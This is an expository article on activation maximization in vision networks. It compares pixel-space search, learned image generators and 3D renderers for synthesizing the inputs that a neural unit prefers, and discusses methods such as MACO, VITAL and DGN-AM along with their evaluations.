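# Pixels, Image Generators and 3D Renderers: Three Ways to Visualize What a Neural Unit Responds To

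## What it means to synthesize an input that a unit prefers

Activation maximization, also called feature visualization by optimization, is a method for studying neural networks that process images. A researcher picks one quantity inside the network, searches for an image that makes it large, and then looks at the image for clues about what the quantity tracks. The simplest version searches over pixels, but the search can also run over the inputs of a learned image generator, or over the settings of a 3D scene that graphics software renders into a picture. This choice determines which images the search can find, so two researchers who study the same part of the same network can end up with very different images.

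### Units and activations

A vision network processes an image in layers, each of which computes new numbers from the numbers below it. A *unit* is whichever of these quantities someone wants to visualize. It can be a single neuron, a channel (one filter applied at every position in the image) or a class output, such as the score for "bell pepper" in a network that classifies photographs. For an image x, the unit outputs a number a(x), its *activation*. A *preferred input*, a term from neuroscience, is an image for which a(x) is high.

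Single neurons can be hard to interpret. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017), in *Feature Visualization*, show one in the image classifier GoogLeNet that responds to cats, foxes and car bodies. Many researchers therefore use units from a second network, a sparse autoencoder, which is trained to rebuild a layer's activations from a small number of active parts. Each part corresponds to a direction in that layer's activations, called a *sparse-autoencoder feature*. Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, use these features because they tend to mix fewer concepts than neurons do. The search barely changes, since a feature's activation is still a number that depends on the image. *SALVE* (2025) describes a search that starts from random noise and adjusts pixels until a chosen feature responds strongly. *Resolving superposition in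 AI for interpretability and cross-modal alignment in patient-neuronal images* (2026) does much the same through an image encoder with fixed weights, with the autoencoder attached to its output.

### Searching by hand

The idea of a preferred input comes from recordings of living brains. Hubel and Wiesel (1959), in *Receptive Fields of Single Neurones in the Cat's Striate Cortex*, projected patterns of light into the eyes of anaesthetized cats while recording from single cells in the visual cortex. One cell responded weakly to a small round spot in the centre of its receptive field (the patch of retina where light can influence the cell) and not at all to a spot that covered the whole field. A narrow vertical slit of light made it fire strongly, but the same slit turned horizontal had no effect. When a cell responded too little to be mapped with small spots, Hubel and Wiesel in effect did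 activation maximization by hand, changing the size, shape and orientation of the pattern until the cell responded clearly.

Hubel and Wiesel came upon edges partly by luck. In his Nobel lecture, *Evolution of Ideas on the Primary Visual Cortex, 1955-1978*, Hubel (1981) recalls that they had spent about a month showing spots and rings to cells that did not respond. During one nine-hour recording, they made no progress for three or four hours. Then, as they pushed a glass slide with a black dot on it into the projector, the cell fired in a rapid burst. It was responding to the faint, straight shadow that the edge of the glass cast on the retina, not to the dot, and it responded only when that line was within a narrow range of orientations. Their test patterns had not included the effective stimulus.

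### Picking from real images

For an artificial network, a dataset serves as the box of slides. One runs every image through the network, sorts the images by the unit's activation a(x), and looks at the top few. These top-activating images are the natural baseline for any synthesis method because they are real and easy to understand.

*Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization*, a survey by Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2019), lists several problems with relying on this procedure alone. It requires testing each unit on a large collection of images. The collection is finite, so it may lack many images that would be informative about the unit, just as Hubel's spots did not include straight lines. It is also often unclear which part of an image matters. If a unit responds to a photograph of a bird on a branch, the cause could be the bird or the branch. Finally, a set of images does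 not by itself describe what the unit responds to. People often look at the top nine images, which may all show one kind of preferred input when the unit has several.

Newer work addresses some of these problems. *NeuronEye* (2026) shows the top-activating patches for a feature with the non-activating regions masked out, so a reader can see where the response comes from. *From Activation to Intervention* (2026) shows a top image and its activation map beside a low-activating image and two reconstructions, one with the feature turned down and one with it turned up. Masking helps distinguish the bird from the branch. It helps less when the colour, texture or shape of a single patch might be responsible, but the reconstructions can help in that case. Masks and activation maps are still limited to the photographs in the dataset.

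Zhou and colleagues also raise a statistical objection. When strong activation is rare, images that pass a cut-off tend to pass it narrowly, so a small change in the cut-off can replace many of the examples and change what the feature appears to mean. They tested this numerically on a two-dimensional toy distribution and found a modest effect. At the strictest setting, 1.9% of the samples that passed lay in a thin band above the cut-off, compared with 0.8% under the softer weighting they propose. It is hard to tell from this test how much the problem matters for photographs.

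Real images still have a large advantage because, as Olah and colleagues point out, a dataset contains varied examples at every level of activation, whereas optimization usually returns one extreme case. They argue for optimizing anyway because it helps separate what causes the unit to activate from what merely appears alongside the cause. A photograph contains both, while a search that starts from noise favors the surroundings only if they also raise the activation.

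### Gradient ascent

Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2009), in *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network*, introduced the term "activation maximization". They noticed that nothing forces the search to stay inside the dataset, and treated it as an optimization problem over all images of a fixed overall size (norm). Their procedure runs like this:

1. Start from an image x₀ in which every pixel has a random value between 0 and 1.
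2. Run the image through the network and compute the gradient ∂a/∂x, which gives, for each pixel, how fast the activation would rise if that pixel's value rose slightly.
3. Change the image a little in that direction: xₜ₊₁ = xₜ + ε · ∂a(xₜ)/∂xₜ, where ε is the step size.
4. Rescale the image to the average norm of the images in the dataset.
5. Repeat from step 2 until the activation hardly grows any more.

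Backpropagation computes the gradient, as it does when training a network, but here the gradient is used to change the image instead of the weights, which stay fixed.

For a unit in the first layer, we can find the preferred input without searching. The unit computes a weighted sum of pixels, w·x, plus a constant. Among all images of norm ρ, the one that maximizes this sum is ρw/‖w‖, which is a picture of the unit's own filter. Step 4 limits the norm because otherwise scaling up the same pattern would raise the activation forever. Deeper units have no such formula, so we have to search for their preferred inputs, and the search may stop at a local maximum.

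Local peaks mattered surprisingly little in the small networks that Erhan and colleagues studied. They trained on 28 × 28 images of handwritten digits and 12 × 12 patches of natural images, tried nine random starting points per unit, and found that most led to roughly the same pattern. With 20 × 20 patches, the search no longer converged to a single optimum. They suspected that the earlier result was possible because the data were simple, and doubted that one simple picture could represent a high-level unit once images got larger.

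### Rubbish images

On networks trained with full-sized photographs, plain gradient ascent on pixels fails differently. It finds images with very high activation, but they look like coloured static. The 2019 survey by Nguyen and colleagues includes one for the "bell pepper" output of CaffeNet, a version of the early classifier AlexNet. The network classifies the image as a bell pepper, though no person would. Nguyen and colleagues call such images *rubbish* examples, or fooling examples.

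The same three researchers had documented the problem five years earlier. In *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014) evolved images by mutating them at random and keeping whichever scored highest for each class. When they mutated pixels directly, the classifier's median confidence across the 1,000 classes of the ImageNet photograph collection was only 21.59% after 20,000 generations, though images for 45 classes reached 99% or more. They then switched to an encoding that favours symmetry and repetition, in which a small network computes each pixel's colour from its position. The median rose to 88.11% after 5,000 generations. People still could not have named the objects, though they could often see a connection once given the label. The "starfish" image, for example, had the orange of a starfish and the blue of water. The researchers' explanation is that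 the search needs to produce only the features that set a class apart from the others, not a whole object. The classifier was again a version of AlexNet, so the percentages are dated, but Zhu and Cangelosi (2025) describe the same problem with raw pixel search in *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization*, which covers later convolutional networks and a vision transformer.

The result looks like static partly because an image has so many adjustable numbers. A 227 × 227 colour image has 154,587. If each moves by a tiny amount δ in the direction that raises the activation, the activation rises by about δ times the sum of the absolute values of the gradient entries. With that many terms, the sum can be large enough to matter even when no single change is visible. Natural images occupy a very small part of the space of possible images, and nothing keeps an unconstrained search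 within that part. The network's architecture also contributes. According to Olah and colleagues, convolutions that skip positions and pooling steps that merge neighbouring values both leave checkerboard patterns in the gradient. They say they do not fully understand why the noise forms.

The unit's response to rubbish images is real, not a measurement error, and it matters a good deal for security. But these images are a poor guide to how the unit responds to photographs.

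### One formula for three families

The remedy is to restrict the search, and nearly all the ways of doing so fit one pattern:

choose z to maximize a(g(z)) − R(z)

Here z is whatever the search varies, g turns z into an image, and R(z) is a penalty on unwanted values of z. Nguyen and colleagues give this formula in their survey for pixels, where g leaves z unchanged, and for a generator network. Similar objectives are still in use. For example, *Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features* (2025) maximizes the summed activation of several neurons minus a weighted penalty.

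R penalizes some images, but a large enough gain in activation can outweigh the penalty, whereas an image that g cannot produce is ruled out however strongly it would activate the unit. The 2014 evolution experiments show how much g can matter. Both runs on photographs used the same classifier and score and differed only in the encoding, yet one ended in static and the other in regular patterns.

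| Family | What the search varies (z) | What makes the image (g) | Which images it can reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel-wise | Pixel values, or a fixed transform of them such as Fourier coefficients | Nothing, or the inverse of the transform | In principle almost any image; hand-written constraints exclude or penalize some |
| Generator | Usually the input code of a generator; in diffusion methods, an image that the model gradually denoises | A learned image model | Images that the model can produce or treats as likely |
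| Renderer | Shape, pose, texture, light and camera of a 3D scene | Rendering software | Pictures of scenes that these parameters can describe |

A method's family depends on what the search varies and what limits the images. A method in which a diffusion model guides the result is a generator method, even if the search updates pixels.

If g is differentiable, we can use the chain rule to backpropagate the activation's gradient through the image to z, and the steps above still work. If it is not, we can optimize the same objective with a gradient-free method, such as evolutionary search.

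The 2019 survey covers the pixel-wise and generator families in full. It mentions the renderer only in its closing list of future directions, where Nguyen and colleagues suggest that varying one controlled factor of a scene, such as the lighting, might give deeper insight into a network.

### The three-term update

The survey also gives a probabilistic reading of the search, which makes the role of the penalty clearer. Let p(x) be an *image prior*, an assumption about which images are likely, and let p(c | x) be the probability that the network's layer assigns to the chosen unit c when the input is x. Multiplying the two gives a joint probability that is high for images that are both plausible and strongly tied to the unit. To draw samples from it, one repeats the update

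xₜ₊₁ = xₜ + ε₁ · ∂log p(c | xₜ)/∂xₜ + ε₂ · ∂log p(xₜ)/∂xₜ + noise of size ε₃

The ε₁ term is a step towards higher activation, and the ε₂ term is a step towards more likely images. The noise randomizes the search, so repeated runs do not all settle on the same image. Without the noise, the update is gradient ascent on activation minus the penalty R(x) = −log p(x).

Older methods correspond to particular settings of the three numbers. With ε₂ and ε₃ at zero, the search treats every image as equally likely and drifts into meaningless images. A bell-shaped (Gaussian) prior centred on the average image multiplies xₜ by (1 − λ) at each step, which fades the picture slightly towards that average. For a generator, the same update applies to its input code instead of x.

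In the ε₁ term, the survey computes p(c | x) with a softmax, so log p(c | x) equals the unit's activation minus log Σⱼ exp aⱼ(x), where j runs over all units in the layer. Following its gradient raises the chosen unit's activation and lowers the others. Nguyen and colleagues want this because an image that maximizes the raw score for "hartebeest" is likely to activate "impala" too, so it fails to show what is particular to either. But Olah and colleagues got better-looking images from raw class scores. The standard explanation is that suppressing the alternatives is often the easiest way to reach a high probability, though Olah and colleagues acknowledge that the softmax may simply be harder to optimize through.

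### Realism, diversity and faithfulness

The results can be compared on three criteria. *Realism* is how closely the synthesized images resemble natural ones. *Diversity* is how much of the range of a unit's preferred inputs a set of images covers. *Faithfulness* is how accurately the images reflect the unit's own behaviour rather than the assumptions of the method.

A stronger prior makes synthesized images more realistic but less faithful to what the unit prefers. Zhou and colleagues formalize this tradeoff by looking for the distribution closest to that of natural images among all distributions whose average activation reaches a target. The solution is proportional to p(x) · exp(β · a(x)), where p(x) is the distribution of natural images, a(x) is the unit's activation, and β grows with the target. At β = 0, it produces ordinary photographs, which are realistic but uninformative about the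 unit. As β rises, activation matters more relative to plausibility. If the ε₁ term of the three-term update uses the raw activation, β corresponds to the ratio of ε₁ to ε₂.

They measure faithfulness by how strongly the images activate the unit, which is narrower than the definition above. An image can score very well on this measure and still mislead. Bladon and Bent (2026), in *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2*, synthesized images for a model that predicts human brain responses. Their images raised the model's predicted response in a face-selective region to about four times its response to a natural photograph of a face. They interpret such images as exaggerated "super-stimuli", not as typical examples of what the region responds to.

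A strong prior carries the opposite risk. The image looks convincing, but Nguyen and colleagues warn that it may be unclear whether a visual feature in it came from the unit, the prior or both.

Maximizing a unit's activation pushes towards a single best image, so producing diverse images requires a separate incentive for them to differ. Olah and colleagues made several images at once and added a term that rewards differences between them. This revealed kinds of preferred input that a single run had missed, but it could also introduce unrelated details, such as eyes, that served only to make the images differ.

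## Searching over pixels

A search over pixels can in principle reach any image, including ones that no photographer has taken and no image generator has learned to draw. The search needs no second network. Researchers write each constraint as a short formula or a few lines of code, so anyone can read it, switch it off and run the search again. Fel, Boissin and colleagues (2023), in *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization*, call such visualizations faithful because they depend only on the model under study, with no learned image model to confound the results.

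Researchers have to write down constraints that keep the search away from coloured static. We don't have a formula for what makes an image look natural, so they have used a series of rough substitutes.

### What each constraint does to the update

A constraint can enter the three-term update as a penalty R(x), whose gradient the search subtracts at every step. Alternatively, one can apply a clean-up operation r to the image each time:

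xₜ₊₁ = r(xₜ) + ε₁ · ∂a(xₜ)/∂xₜ

As Nguyen and colleagues point out, this second form is more general, because r need not be differentiable.

L2 decay, the Gaussian prior from the three-term update, can be written in either form. At each step it fades the image by a fraction λ = ε₂/σ², where σ² is the variance of the Gaussian. This prevents extreme values, but it treats each pixel separately, so a smooth patch and a patch of static with the same contrast get the same penalty.

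Total variation measures how much neighbouring pixels differ. For each pixel, it takes the differences from the pixel below and the pixel to the right, squares both, adds them and takes the square root, then sums the results over the image. In a 224 × 224 grey image with values from 0 (black) to 1 (white), a single sharp edge between black and white running from top to bottom has a total variation of about 223. A faint checkerboard that alternates between 0.45 and 0.55 has a total variation of about 7,000, because every pixel differs from its neighbours. The penalty therefore suppresses static much more than outlines, though it also penalizes real edges and textures.

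Blurring has a similar effect. We can write any image as a sum of waves, from broad gradations of light and dark (low frequencies) to fine detail (high frequencies). A blur shrinks each wave by a factor that depends on its frequency. *Feature Visualization* describes this as an L2 penalty on each wave, scaled by frequency, so blurring is L2 decay in which fine detail fades fastest. Real edges fade along with the noise, but a bilateral filter, which averages a pixel mainly with neighbours of similar value, preserves more of them. Blurring the gradient instead of the image makes fine detail build up slowly, though it can still appear if the gradient keeps adding it.

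With random jitter, rotation and scaling, the program instead shifts, turns or resizes the image slightly at random before each step and computes the gradient through the altered copy. Over many steps, the search raises the average activation across these changes. This tends to reduce static, because the effect of static depends on how it lines up with the network's filters, while a shape such as an eye stays the same when it moves three pixels. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert found that even small changes helped a lot. At each of 2,560 steps, they padded the image, shifted it by up to 16 pixels, resized it by up to 5%, rotated it by up to 5 degrees, shifted it again by up to 8 pixels and cropped off the padding.

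The last group of constraints pushes small patches of the image to resemble patches of real photographs. One version penalizes the distance between each patch and the most similar one in a database of patches from training photographs. Another fits a Gaussian mixture (a weighted sum of bell-shaped distributions) to real patches and favours patches that are likely under it. Both make colours more realistic. They also use more information from real images than a smoothness penalty does, so they come close to being learned image models.

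### Pieces of pepper

For CaffeNet's "bell pepper" output, unconstrained search produced coloured static. The constraints above improve the images a great deal, and pepper is often recognizable. But Nguyen and colleagues observe that such an image may contain several segments of bell pepper scattered across the canvas and no whole pepper.

The constraints allow this because total variation, blurring and patch statistics only relate nearby pixels to each other. Five well-drawn fragments can satisfy them as easily as one complete vegetable. Jitter doesn't help either, since a scattered image is still scattered after a small shift. Each additional patch of shiny green skin may also raise the activation.

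Perhaps the search drew only fragments because the classifier learned only local features, such as the shiny skin, which might be enough to tell peppers from the other classes. Or perhaps the classifier did learn the shape of a whole pepper, but the search failed to draw one because that requires coordinated changes across the canvas, while each pixel moves separately. Nguyen and colleagues leave both possibilities open. The picture is consistent with either, so we can't conclude from it that the network ignores shape.

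People have tried to get coherent objects from pixel search by starting from an average of training images, by concentrating changes near the centre of the canvas, or by painting at successively larger scales while following gradients from several output layers in turn. According to the survey, these methods helped somewhat but added settings to tune, and the results still looked far from real photographs.

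The older constraints are good enough for some units. *SALVE* applies them almost unchanged to sparse-autoencoder features in ResNet-18, a convolutional classifier that the study fine-tuned on ten classes. The search maximizes the feature's activation minus an L2 penalty and a total variation penalty, with random shifts, resizing and rotation at every step. For a feature that responds mainly to golf balls, the search turned noise into circular shapes and then into objects with a golf ball's texture. This is a favourable case, because most of a golf ball's appearance is its round outline and dimpled surface. *SALVE* also used heat maps to locate features in photographs, and edited the classifier's weights to test what the features did. Suppressing the "church" feature this way cut accuracy on churches to nearly zero with little effect on the other classes.

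### Changing the coordinates

Olah and colleagues made a different kind of change in *Feature Visualization*. Instead of penalizing high frequencies, they changed the variables over which the search runs. The search adjusts a set of wave strengths z, and the image is

x = F⁻¹(w ⊙ z)

where F⁻¹ is the inverse Fourier transform, which adds the waves up into an image, and w multiplies each wave by a fixed weight. Natural images contain much more energy at low frequencies than at high ones. The weights account for this, so that in the new coordinates all frequencies of a typical image have equal energy.

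They treated colour in the same way. In photographs, the red, green and blue values at a point tend to rise and fall together, so Olah and colleagues measured these correlations in the training set and used the Cholesky decomposition, a standard matrix factorization, to define three uncorrelated colour coordinates.

A toy case shows what this does to the search. Suppose an image has only two adjustable parts: a broad shape with strength s, and fine static with strength n. The activation rises by 1 for each unit of s and by 3 for each unit of n. Gradient ascent then moves n three times as fast as s, and the image fills with static. Now write n = 0.1m and search over s and m. A unit of m raises the activation by only 0.3, so m moves 0.3 for every 1 that s moves, and n moves a tenth of that, or 0.03. The search now goes almost entirely towards the shape. (Olah and colleagues used Adam, an optimizer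 that evens out step sizes across coordinates. With Adam, the weight of 0.1 slows the static by a factor of about 10 instead of 100.)

We can convert between s, n and s, m in both directions, so every image is still available and has the same activation as before. The peaks are therefore the same too. But a deep network's activation has many peaks, and the one the search reaches depends on where it starts and which direction it moves in. The set of starting points that lead to a given peak is that peak's basin of attraction. *Differentiable Image Parameterizations* (Mordvintsev, Pezzotti and colleagues, 2018) explains that changing the parameterization changes the sizes of these basins, and so changes the likely result.

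Olah and colleagues weren't sure this explanation was complete. They thought the new coordinates might only speed up a search that would eventually reach the same result. This idea is supported by the fact that the activation kept improving as they increased the number of steps exponentially, so the search had not converged. But the change of coordinates reduced high-frequency patterns even when they turned off the other constraints. I put weight on the first observation because it complicates the claim that constraints on pixel search are easy to read. If the search stops before it converges, the number of steps also constrains the image, even though it isn't part of the objective.

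### MACO

The Fourier parameterization worked well on GoogLeNet, but Fel and colleagues report that it fails on large modern classifiers however many random transformations one adds. To find out why, they used it on a vision transformer (a network that cuts an image into patches and relates them to one another) to synthesize ten images for each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes. On average, these images had much more energy at high frequencies than real photographs do. They didn't see this in older networks such as VGG. They suggest that low weights on high frequencies only slow the buildup of static, which still appears if the network is deep enough.

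Their method, MACO, fixes how much of each frequency the image contains. Each wave has a magnitude, which is how strong it is, and a phase, which is where its crests fall. In symbols, z = r · e^(iφ). MACO sets r to the average magnitudes of a set of natural images such as ImageNet and searches only over φ:

choose φ to maximize the average of a(τ(F⁻¹(r · e^(iφ)))) over random transformations τ

They let the phase vary because experiments on human vision suggest that people recognize objects mainly by phase. The search has no penalty term to tune and half as many numbers to adjust. It uses only two random transformations, adding a little noise and cropping to about 25% of the image.

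Unlike the change of coordinates, fixing all the magnitudes shrinks the set of reachable images. For example, it fixes the total contrast, so MACO can't produce a nearly blank canvas with one faint mark. The contrast has to appear somewhere in the image, whether or not the unit responds to it. MACO can also produce a transparency mask, which fades out areas where the gradient stayed small during the search.

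For the evaluation, Fel and colleagues used two vision transformers and a ResNet. For each network, they synthesized 500 images, each for a different ImageNet class. They compared MACO with the Fourier method and an older pixel search, but left out methods that use learned image models because those would automatically score better on realism.

- On FID, a distance between the features of synthesized and real images (lower is better), MACO beat the Fourier method by only about 2% to 8%.
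- On a second distance, measured from each image to real images of its class inside the network, MACO did better by 19% to 40%.
- They also gave the images to six other classifiers. These recognized the intended class in 48% to 97% of MACO's images, compared with 20% to 64% of the Fourier images, and MACO was ahead in all 18 pairings.

The third result is the most persuasive of these, because static tailored to one network would be less likely to fool six others.

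Fel and colleagues also recruited 191 people for an experiment. Participants saw two copies of a photograph, each with a square covering a different part, and had to say which copy would activate a class output more. Some had MACO images to help them, some had Fourier images and some had nothing. The researchers excluded 17 participants who did significantly worse than chance. Compared with having no images, MACO images multiplied the odds of a correct answer by about 2.0 with the transparency mask and about 2.5 without it. For someone who would otherwise be right 60% of the time, 2.5 times the odds means being right about 79% of the time. The Fourier images gave no significant benefit. All the units were class outputs, so participants who recognized the object in the picture already knew roughly what to look for. We can't assume the same benefit for hidden units, which may not correspond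 to anything with a name.

In an ablation on one of the transformers, Fel and colleagues removed the random crops and the noise. The class score that the images reached rose from about 5 to 11.7, but the images became less realistic, with FID worsening from about 208 to 325. They also acknowledge that a realistic image isn't necessarily a good explanation. If a network relies on something odd, a faithful picture of it may need a spectrum unlike that of natural images, which MACO doesn't allow.

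*Feature Accentuation* (2024) concludes that MACO is over-constrained when the goal is to change a photograph to raise a unit's activation, and it offers some evidence for this. With the magnitudes fixed to those of the photograph, MACO's results were slightly noisier and lower in contrast than those of the Fourier method.

### VITAL

Fixing the spectrum doesn't prevent repetition, because an image covered in pieces of pepper can still have an ordinary spectrum. *VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) addresses this by changing the goal of the search. It still searches over pixels, but for an image that produces the same distribution of activations inside the network as real reference images do, rather than one that maximizes the unit's activation.

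For a class output, the references are 50 random training photographs of that class. For a hidden unit, they are the 50 patches of training images that activate it most, with no more than one patch from any photograph. The comparison then works as follows:

1. Run the references through the network. For each channel in several layers, sort its activations over all positions in the image.
2. Average the sorted lists, so that each channel has a typical highest value, a typical second-highest value, and so on.
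3. Do the same sorting for the synthesized image, and penalize the squared difference at each rank.
4. Change the pixels to reduce the total, plus small L2 and total variation penalties.

Suppose a channel responds to pepper skin, and its activations at four positions of the synthesized image are 9, 8, 7 and 1. If the typical sorted values for real peppers are 9, 1, 0 and 0, the search keeps the 9 and lowers the other three values to 1, 0 and 0. One patch of skin remains in the image, and the repeated patches fade. But sorting discards position, so matching the sorted values controls how often a feature appears but not where. That may be why VITAL still does poorly on complex arrangements. Görgün and colleagues list an ambulance and a vacuum cleaner among the failures.

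For hidden units, VITAL also multiplies each activation by a relevance score, which estimates how much that activation contributed to the unit's output. Photographs that activate an ear detector often contain grass, for example, and matching all their activations without this weighting would put grass in the image too. The scores come from layer-wise relevance propagation, which traces a unit's output back through the layers below.

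Görgün and colleagues tested the class images on five networks, with three random starts per ImageNet class. They checked whether the studied network assigned each image to the intended class, and whether CLIP, a separate model trained to match images with text, did too. The table gives results for ResNet50, a convolutional network, and ViT-L-32, a large vision transformer. DeepInversion is an earlier method that raises the class score while matching statistics of the network's features.

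| Images | ResNet50: assigned to the intended class | ResNet50: FID | ResNet50: recognized by CLIP | ViT-L-32: recognized by CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real photographs | – | – | 69.11% | 65.83% |
| Fourier | 21.30% | 422.44 | 6.73% | 10.30% |
| MACO | 29.43% | 360.74 | 12.87% | 17.53% |
| DeepInversion | 100.00% | 35.76 | 29.90% | – |
| VITAL | 99.90% | 58.79 | 66.62% | 55.97% |

The CLIP results are more informative than the FID scores. FID compares feature distributions, which is close to what VITAL optimizes, whereas CLIP was not used to make the images.

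I'm less sure how to interpret MACO's scores here. In this test, ResNet50 recognized only 29% of the images synthesized from it, while in Fel and colleagues' test, other classifiers recognized at least 82% of the MACO images made from a ResNet. The two groups used different image sizes and different versions of the network. Size may well matter, because when Görgün and colleagues ran MACO at 1024 × 1024 pixels, they found the images more readable, but ResNet50's accuracy on them fell to about 2%. So the automatic scores depend a lot on the settings and don't always match human judgments of readability.

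Görgün and colleagues also ran a study with 58 people, in three parts:

- Participants saw a class name and scored from 1 to 5 how well each picture reflected it. VITAL received about ten times as many high scores (4 or 5) as the other methods.
- They scored pictures of hidden units for how well they matched real image patches that activate the unit. Here the comparison was only with MACO, and again VITAL received about ten times as many high scores.
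- They described a picture in their own words without being told the class. A text model then measured how close the description was to the true label. VITAL's median similarity was more than 0.2 higher than that of the other methods, on a scale where its weakest 5% of pictures scored about 0.5 and the others' weakest about 0.25.

The second part is biased towards VITAL, which builds its pictures from this kind of patch. The third part is a fairer test because it contains no clues to the answer.

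A further study with 42 people used covered photographs, much as Fel and colleagues had. For hidden units, participants chose correctly 95% of the time with VITAL, 89% with MACO and 87% with the Fourier method. These high percentages are hard to interpret because the reported results include no group without visualizations. In a pilot by Fel and colleagues, people without visualizations got 83% right before the researchers made the task harder.

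By default, VITAL's loss for a class output contains the activations of the layers below it and no term for the output itself. The class affects the image only through the photographs, which people selected by label. So the image for "pepper" shows how the network represents pictures of peppers, and that can include things the "pepper" output ignores. When Görgün and colleagues added relevance scores to the search for "agaric", a kind of mushroom, the picture showed only the cap and the colour associated with its spores. The stem, which appears in the default version, apparently matters little to the classification. They describe this as a trade-off between being easy for people to understand and being faithful to the model's reasoning.

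The evidence is better for hidden units. A test on 90 hidden units in ResNet50 compared each unit's activation on synthesized images with its activation on the 50 photographs that activate it most. A VITAL image activated the unit more strongly than a photograph from that set about 56% of the time, compared with 31% for the Fourier method and 26% for MACO. This is surprising because the other two methods maximize activation directly and VITAL does not.

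### The look that constraints add

The pictures produced by pixel search always reflect the constraints on the search as well as the unit's preference. The survey by Nguyen and colleagues places the results of seven methods side by side for the same CaffeNet outputs, and the pictures differ in colour, smoothness and layout. Blurring removes sharp edges from every unit's picture, whether or not the unit responds to them. Görgün and colleagues note that VITAL's images sometimes resemble paintings by Édouard Manet. Someone who sees only one of these pictures may think the unit prefers a style that came from the constraint.

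Defenders reply that anyone can check a constraint's effect by removing it and seeing what changes, as Fel and colleagues did with crops and noise. They also argue that these constraints contain no objects. A smoothness penalty or an average spectrum carries no information about dogs, so if a dog's eye appears in the picture, it came from the network. *Feature Visualization* makes roughly this case for weak constraints, arguing that they avoid misleading correlations, though they are less connected to how the network behaves on real images.

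I find the second reply convincing for recognizable parts such as eyes, wheels and fur, but much less so for sharpness, colour and contrast, which the constraints control. The first reply is also limited, because removing every constraint brings back static rather than a neutral picture. Comparing networks is harder still. Nguyen and colleagues note that networks of different depths often need different settings, so a difference between two pictures may come from the settings alone.

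VITAL has only part of the second defence, because its reference photographs contain objects. Görgün and colleagues tested how much VITAL's images depend on these photographs by adding 20 from outside the class to the reference set. CLIP's recognition rate fell from 66.62% to 47.30%, but ResNet50 still assigned 99.93% of the images to the intended class, so its own classifications did not reveal that the references had changed the images.

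## Searching through a learned image generator

VITAL uses 50 photographs to work out what a unit's preferred input should look like, while generator methods use a whole dataset. They search for the preferred input using a network that has already been trained to produce images, on ImageNet or a similar collection. Older methods vary the network's input, a list of numbers called a *code*, and evaluate the image it produces. Newer methods steer a diffusion model, a kind of generator that gradually turns noise into a picture.

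### Why a learned model helps

An image of scattered bell pepper fragments satisfies hand-written constraints as easily as an image of a whole pepper. A generator trained on a million photographs of objects has learned much about how an object's parts fit together, so nobody has to write that down as a formula.

The generator also changes what a single step of the search does. By the chain rule, the gradient for one number in the code, z, is a sum over all the pixels it affects:

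∂a/∂z = Σᵢ (∂xᵢ/∂z) · (∂a/∂xᵢ)

Suppose the code number z controls how green a pepper is, and raising it by 1 raises the green value of 1,000 pixels by 1 each. At each of these pixels, the activation's gradient is the sum of a constant 0.1, because the unit responds to green skin, and static that alternates between +1 and −1. A search over pixels mostly follows the static, which is ten times as strong. The gradient for z adds up the gradients at all 1,000 pixels, so the static cancels, the constant parts total 100, and the search makes the whole pepper greener. This works as long as no combination of code numbers produces the static, which is roughly what it means for a generator to be a good image prior.

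### Inverting a layer

Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2016), in *Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks*, called their version of this search DGN-AM, for "deep generator network" and "activation maximization". They used a generator that Dosovitskiy and Brox had already trained and published. It reverses part of CaffeNet. When CaffeNet processes a photograph, its first fully connected layer, fc6, outputs 4,096 numbers that summarize the whole image. The generator is trained to reproduce the photograph from those numbers.

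Its training combined three losses:

- The reconstruction loss is the squared difference between the pixels of the output and those of the original photograph.
- The feature loss makes the same comparison after both images have passed through the lower layers of CaffeNet.
- The adversarial loss comes from a second network, the discriminator, which learns at the same time to distinguish the generator's outputs from real photographs. The generator's loss is higher when the discriminator succeeds.

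The first loss alone would favour blurry images, because an average of several plausible images has a fairly small pixel error. The other two losses favour realistic detail.

With the generator G finished and its weights fixed, the search for a unit's preferred input goes as follows:

1. Start from a random code y.
2. Run y through G to get an image, and run the image through the network under study to get the activation a(G(y)).
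3. Backpropagate from the unit through both networks to y, and move y in the direction that raises the activation.
4. Shrink y slightly towards zero. This is L2 decay again, applied to the code instead of the pixels, with a weight of 0.005.
5. Clip each of the 4,096 numbers to the range from 0 to 3σ, where σ is that number's standard deviation over real images.
6. Repeat from step 2. The image made from the final code is the visualization.

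Clipping substantially improved the images. G was trained only on codes from photographs, so its output can be almost anything when a code has extreme values. The lower limit is 0 because fc6 never outputs a negative number.

Nguyen and colleagues tried random combinations of decay weight, learning rate and number of steps, and kept those whose images looked best. They could not have used activation to make this choice, because they found no correlation between how strongly an image activated a unit and how recognizable it was. Choosing by eye is a reasonable way to get readable pictures, but it means the results also reflect a human preference for such pictures.

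The results also depend on which layer the generator inverts. When they used generators that invert CaffeNet's convolutional layers, the search again produced repeated fragments. With fully connected layers, it produced coherent objects, and fc6 gave the best ones. They suggest this is because each number in a convolutional code describes only a small patch, so the code doesn't specify whether the picture contains one robin or four. Every number in an fc6 code, by contrast, depends on the whole image. Convolutional codes are also much longer, which may make the search harder.

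This comparison helps show whether pixel search produced scattered pieces of pepper because the classifier ignores global shape. Here the classifier stayed the same and only the code changed, yet the images showed whole objects instead of fragments. Nguyen and colleagues concluded that even the output layer captures a lot of global structure, contrary to their earlier suggestion that classifiers often learn only distinctive colours and textures. The conclusion holds only if the structure doesn't come entirely from the generator, and they tested this separately.

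### How far one generator reaches

Training a new generator for every network takes a lot of computation, so Nguyen and colleagues tested whether the one trained to invert CaffeNet also worked on other networks. It worked well on an AlexNet trained to recognize places, producing rooms and landscapes even though the generator's own training images mostly show objects. It did worse on GoogLeNet and worse still on a 50-layer ResNet, although both were trained on the same ImageNet photographs as CaffeNet. That may be because their architectures differ from CaffeNet's, or because gradients propagate less well through deeper networks. Either way, getting clearer pictures from one network than from another doesn't show that it has learned clearer concepts.

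In hidden layers, DGN-AM and an older pixel method often showed a unit detecting the same thing, and DGN-AM's images had more realistic colours and textures. But DGN-AM produced poor images of human and animal faces. If a unit responds most to faces, a poor image of its preferred input could be due more to the generator than to the unit.

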